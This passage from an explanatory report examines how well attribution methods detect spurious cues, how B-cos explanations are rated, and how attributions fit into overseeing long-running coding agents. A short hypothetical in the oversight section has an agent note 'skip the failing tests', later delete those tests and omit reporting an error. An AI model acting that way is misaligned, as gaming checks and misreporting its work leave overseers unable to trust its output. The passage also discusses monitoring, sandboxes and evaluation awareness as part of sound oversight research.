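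### Finding a cue nobody suspected

A main reason to want attributions is to catch models that rely on something they shouldn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether attributions can do this by planting misleading cues in training images. In one experiment, they added a hospital tag to every training X-ray of a hand from a child before puberty. They counted a network as relying on the tag if adding it to other X-rays switched more than 85% of the network's answers to "pre-puberty", and as normal if each planted cue changed fewer than 10%.

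When the X-ray contained the tag, maps from the faulty networks usually highlighted it. Across three datasets and four gradient-based methods, their similarity to a map showing only the tag ranged from 0.47 to 0.88, on a scale where unrelated images score near 0. But maps from normal networks, which ignored the tag, scored 0.41 to 0.81, so a bright tag on the map is weak evidence that the network uses the tag. The methods were also poor at revealing reliance on a blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

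Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend deploying a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For the faulty classifier, the median was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not participants had been warned about possible spurious cues. The maps made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject it. Participants rejected it, with a median of 2, only when they had been warned and were shown the results of a method that tests for concepts the user names.

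*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It introduces a score for comparing all types of explanation on cues unknown to the user, and argues that some post-hoc explanations may detect these cues effectively.

Adebayo and colleagues studied only ordinary networks. Redesigned networks might produce fewer false alarms, as adversarially trained ones did on BlockMNIST, but redesign is much less likely to help with missed cues. If an X-ray has no tag, a perfectly faithful map of it shows no tag, even if the network would change its answer when one was added. To find the problem, someone must examine images that have tags, or add tags and see whether the answer changes.

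People find built-in attributions clearer. Wang and colleagues had five annotators rate explanations for 50 texts, and the B-cos explanations scored significantly higher than those from three post-hoc methods on both clarity and agreement with the annotators' own reasoning. But the annotators did not have to find a defect, and the skin-image and Fashion MNIST studies showed that a pleasing map can easily mislead.

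### Overseeing an agent that runs for days

An attribution explains only one of the many outputs an agent produces while working on a software project. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the graph for a single token had 55 nodes after standard pruning. At that rate, a run of 100,000 tokens would yield 5.5 million nodes, more than anyone could read.

The steps also depend on one another. Suppose an agent writes "skip the failing tests" in its notes and deletes the tests an hour later. An exact attribution for the deletion might correctly point to the note, but an overseer wants to know why the agent wrote it, which requires attributing an earlier step. If the relevant information passed through a file, a tool or another agent, part of the chain lies outside the model. A harmful omission, such as not reporting an error, has no single output to explain.

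Current oversight of agents relies mainly on methods other than attribution. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk from misaligned models is limited, based partly on experience with earlier models and alignment tests, and partly on monitoring, sandboxes and code review. It lists undetected evaluation awareness among the ways this assessment could be wrong. Attribution could help investigators find what caused a suspicious step after a monitor has flagged it. Faster and more accurate attributions would let investigators check more steps, but the investigators would still depend on the monitor to find the suspicious ones.

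### The case for adoption

The case for adoption is strongest for small and medium-sized classifiers that make important decisions, such as those that read medical scans. Their owners can often convert an existing network, losing at most a few points of accuracy, and get an explanation from a single backward pass. The number of inputs is limited, each decision is independent of the others, and an expert can check a suspicious attribution map by altering the image and running the network again.

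For large language models, supporters can argue that waiting also has a drawback, because companies that test designs only after a model is finished can choose only among changes the finished model tolerates. Training pairs of small models with and without a change would cost little compared with a full training run and would show early whether the penalty grows. This argument still applies if post-hoc tools improve, because their largest known gaps come from attention and normalization, which a designer could alter.

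A laboratory could also adopt a design for research only, by applying it to a copy of its model. Investigators would get exact measurements from the copy without affecting customers. They would have to confirm every finding on the original, because altering a model can change how it works. GPT-2's confidence neurons, for example, stopped working in the copies without normalization.

### The case against

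A developer of frontier models could accept every faithfulness result in the table and still decline to adopt any of the designs. The scaling calculation suggests that a seemingly trivial loss could more than double the cost of training, and the extra compute might improve safety more if spent on monitoring and testing. Most of the improvements also concern only the final step, from components to logits or from pixels to classes. The hardest questions in recent system cards are about what a model's internal features mean and whether it behaves differently when its input looks like a test. No one has shown that any design in the table can answer these questions in a frontier-scale model.

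Redesign can also introduce faults. The B-cos text classifier relied more strongly on the word "black", and GPT-2 XL without normalization failed on a few unusual files. An overseer would replace a model whose weaknesses developers know fairly well with one that is easier to explain in some ways but less familiar in others.

For frontier language models, this case is currently the stronger one, mainly because the benefit is unproven. Researchers could test for the benefit by repeating Adebayo and colleagues' experiment. They would train two language models of several billion parameters that differ only in their design, plant the same hidden fault in both, and give auditors the same time and the best available tools for each. If the auditors found the fault more often in the redesigned model, developers could weigh a measured gain against the extra compute.
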